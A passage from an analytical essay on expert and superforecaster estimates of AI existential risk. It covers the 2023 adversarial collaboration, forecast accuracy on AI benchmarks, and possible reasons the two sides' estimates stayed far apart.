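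Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better, though there is little reason to expect that from the results of the 2023 project.

### Newcomers and specialists

Estimates moved more at a public event at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after it. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose by 6 percentage points. Most people did not change their answers, but 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The average change among these 35 people was a rise of about 15 points.

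People who knew least about the subject moved most. Only two self-described experts changed their estimates, too few to show which way experts tend to move. Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to their familiarity with the subject, but afterwards less familiar people gave higher estimates. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts this pattern, because more of the arguments are new to newcomers. But people who already know a field's arguments may also hold firmer views for other reasons, and these participants were an audience at an event, not a panel in discussion.

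Several groups now estimate AI risks with the IDEA protocol, which produces estimates from before and after a discussion. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts took part in a two-round exercise. Each expert gave 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and the whole process took weeks or months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that the organisers pay special attention to the estimates on which experts disagree most, and that experts do not have to reach consensus or revise anything. Such panels could eventually provide hundreds of paired estimates, but the nine experts were chosen for convenience, so any pattern in their estimates might not hold for other experts.

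### How accurate the tournament's forecasters were

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

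Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
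| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. Rapid general progress in language models probably drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. For any single outcome, the ratio of the two groups' probabilities favours the experts by only between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

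Experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field, which AI happened to make.

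The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. Averaging usually helps in this way, but it could not remove the error about AI that participants shared. On the Olympiad question, any average of the two groups' figures lies between 2.3% and 8.6%, so no weighting of the two groups would have made the outcome seem likely. Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

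The four AI results suggest that the participants shared a bias, though the results are too closely related to show how large it is. General pessimism about technology does not explain it, because both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected those machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured only 0.01 million.

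The underestimates of AI progress do not show who is right about the danger. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk. Karger also found that the people most and least worried about AI had given similar short-range forecasts, so the two groups could hardly have differed much in accuracy. He compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start. The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI by 2100, so learning that it will arrive sooner would address only part of their argument.

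### Why the two sides stayed apart

Misunderstanding between the two sides is the simplest explanation and may have played some part, but it was probably not enough to sustain a 250-fold difference. It could apply to the tournament, where comment threads were slow, but it fits the adversarial collaboration poorly. Those participants had weeks of contact, and the institute found that each side could summarize the other's arguments well. However, one reader of the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned participants' case left out its opening argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

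Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that part of the difference comes from asking for a single probability. He splits a person's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Someone who says 25% could mean that the evidence is 25% for catastrophe and 75% against, or that it is 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with the remaining 99.6% unknown. The ratio is the same in both cases, but a government might respond to them quite differently.

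The form of the question can matter for very small probabilities. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the typical answer by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format. Lohn's distinction also can't explain the 405-year difference between the two sides' dates for AI taking over from humans, because nobody had to express those dates as probabilities.

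Differing priors explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of nuclear and biological risk, which suggests that general beliefs about the world's fragility affected all three estimates.

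But priors can't be the whole explanation. People who differ only in their priors should respond to the same evidence with the same shift in log-odds, as in the earlier example of the researcher and the economist. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' median rose by about 0.2 in log-odds, while the concerned participants' median fell by about 0.3. Either the participants gave some weight to each other's opinions, or each side learned something from the other, or the changes had nothing to do with the discussion.

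The size of the disagreement also makes it hard for a good argument to have a visible effect. The institute lists four main points of dispute:

- how soon AI will far surpass people in all relevant areas
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

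Suppose that a catastrophe requires the worse answer on all four points. Someone who gives each worse answer a 71% chance would put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and a sceptic who gives each an 18% chance would put it at 0.1%. If the sceptic then adopts her opponent's probability on one point, her estimate rises only to 0.4%, which is still about 60 times lower than her opponent's. The real sceptics' median rose only to 0.12%, so most of them seem not to have conceded even one point.

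They may have had good reasons. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. The organisers had also chosen the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for their opposing views, so the disagreement itself gave neither group a reason to change its estimates. Participants should have responded only to what the other group knew or argued.

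Each side in the tournament could question how the other was selected. Karger mentions three superforecasters who declined to participate because they thought the risks were negligible, and suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to participate. Among those who took part, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

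Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

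Honest disagreement could also produce the first of these patterns. If AI's growth will be exponential, its early years may look ordinary, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2070 need not expect anything unusual in 2024. Honest disagreement explains the second pattern less well, because that pattern concerns a checkable fact about other participants. But people often assume that others share their views, and they can do so without searching selectively for evidence. Faulmüller and colleagues' hidden-profile experiment shows that first preferences can distort how people judge new facts, so the mechanism is plausible. To show that it operated here, researchers would have to record which arguments each side read and how each side rated them.

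Loyalty to a camp is equally plausible and no easier to prove. One participant in the tournament wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to peers' views could reflect loyalty, but it is also sensible for people who trust their peers to notice good evidence. If loyalty had been the strongest influence, the concerned participants' estimates would probably not have moved towards their opponents'.

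The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that it rests on several long-range assumptions that no near-term event can settle, and that each side has reasonable grounds for discounting the other. Biased search may also help keep those assumptions in place. Disagreements in other fields can persist too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists in other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scientists could run new studies to test their disagreement, which people arguing about the year 2100 cannot do.

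### Which laboratory effects appeared

The variance of estimates typically fell by about 64% in the laboratory trials that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed. In the 2023 project, the squared gap between the two sides' medians fell by 36% when measured in percentage points and by 16% in log-odds. Convergence was clearly weaker in the project, although the comparison is rough because it ignores variation within each side. The project's participants had spent months or years forming their views, whereas a student guessing the length of a border has little reason to prefer their own number to other people's.

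The two sides did not polarize either. Theories based on group identity predict that rival camps will move apart, but the two medians moved slightly closer together. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, though one would expect it to rise if they had mainly reinforced one another. They spent the project in contact with sceptics, so this is weak evidence about a panel made up entirely of worried experts.

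Combining many forecasts clearly improved accuracy but did not remove a shared bias, both effects described in earlier sections. Nobody tested whether members failed to share useful facts that only they knew, since that would require knowing who held which facts at the start. The published results also don't show whether the more accurate members had more influence.

### No group that revised alone

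None of these projects randomly assigned some people to reconsider their estimates without discussion, so we can't tell how much of any change the discussion caused. The convergence in the 2023 project could be a statistical effect called regression to the mean. People's estimates vary somewhat from day to day, and people chosen for unusually high or low estimates tend to give less extreme ones the next time. This would lower the concerned participants' median and raise the sceptics', which is what happened. This effect would matter less if the organisers had chosen people for long-held views rather than for a particular estimate.

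The missing comparison also weakens the conclusion that discussion had no effect. For example, if news about AI during the eight weeks would have raised the concerned participants' median from 25% to 30% without discussion, then discussion lowered it by 10 points, twice the observed change. In the tournament, news and argument could have pushed estimates in opposite directions and left them unchanged. At the Harvard event, some people might have raised their estimates just because the second questionnaire made them reconsider the question.

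The accuracy results don't yet show whether four months of discussion improved the tournament's forecasts, because the gain from taking the median could have come without any discussion. To measure what discussion added, researchers would have to compare the median of the first forecasts with the median of the last. Only the short-range questions have known answers so far, and Karger said that too few people gave both early and late forecasts on them to measure how their views had converged.
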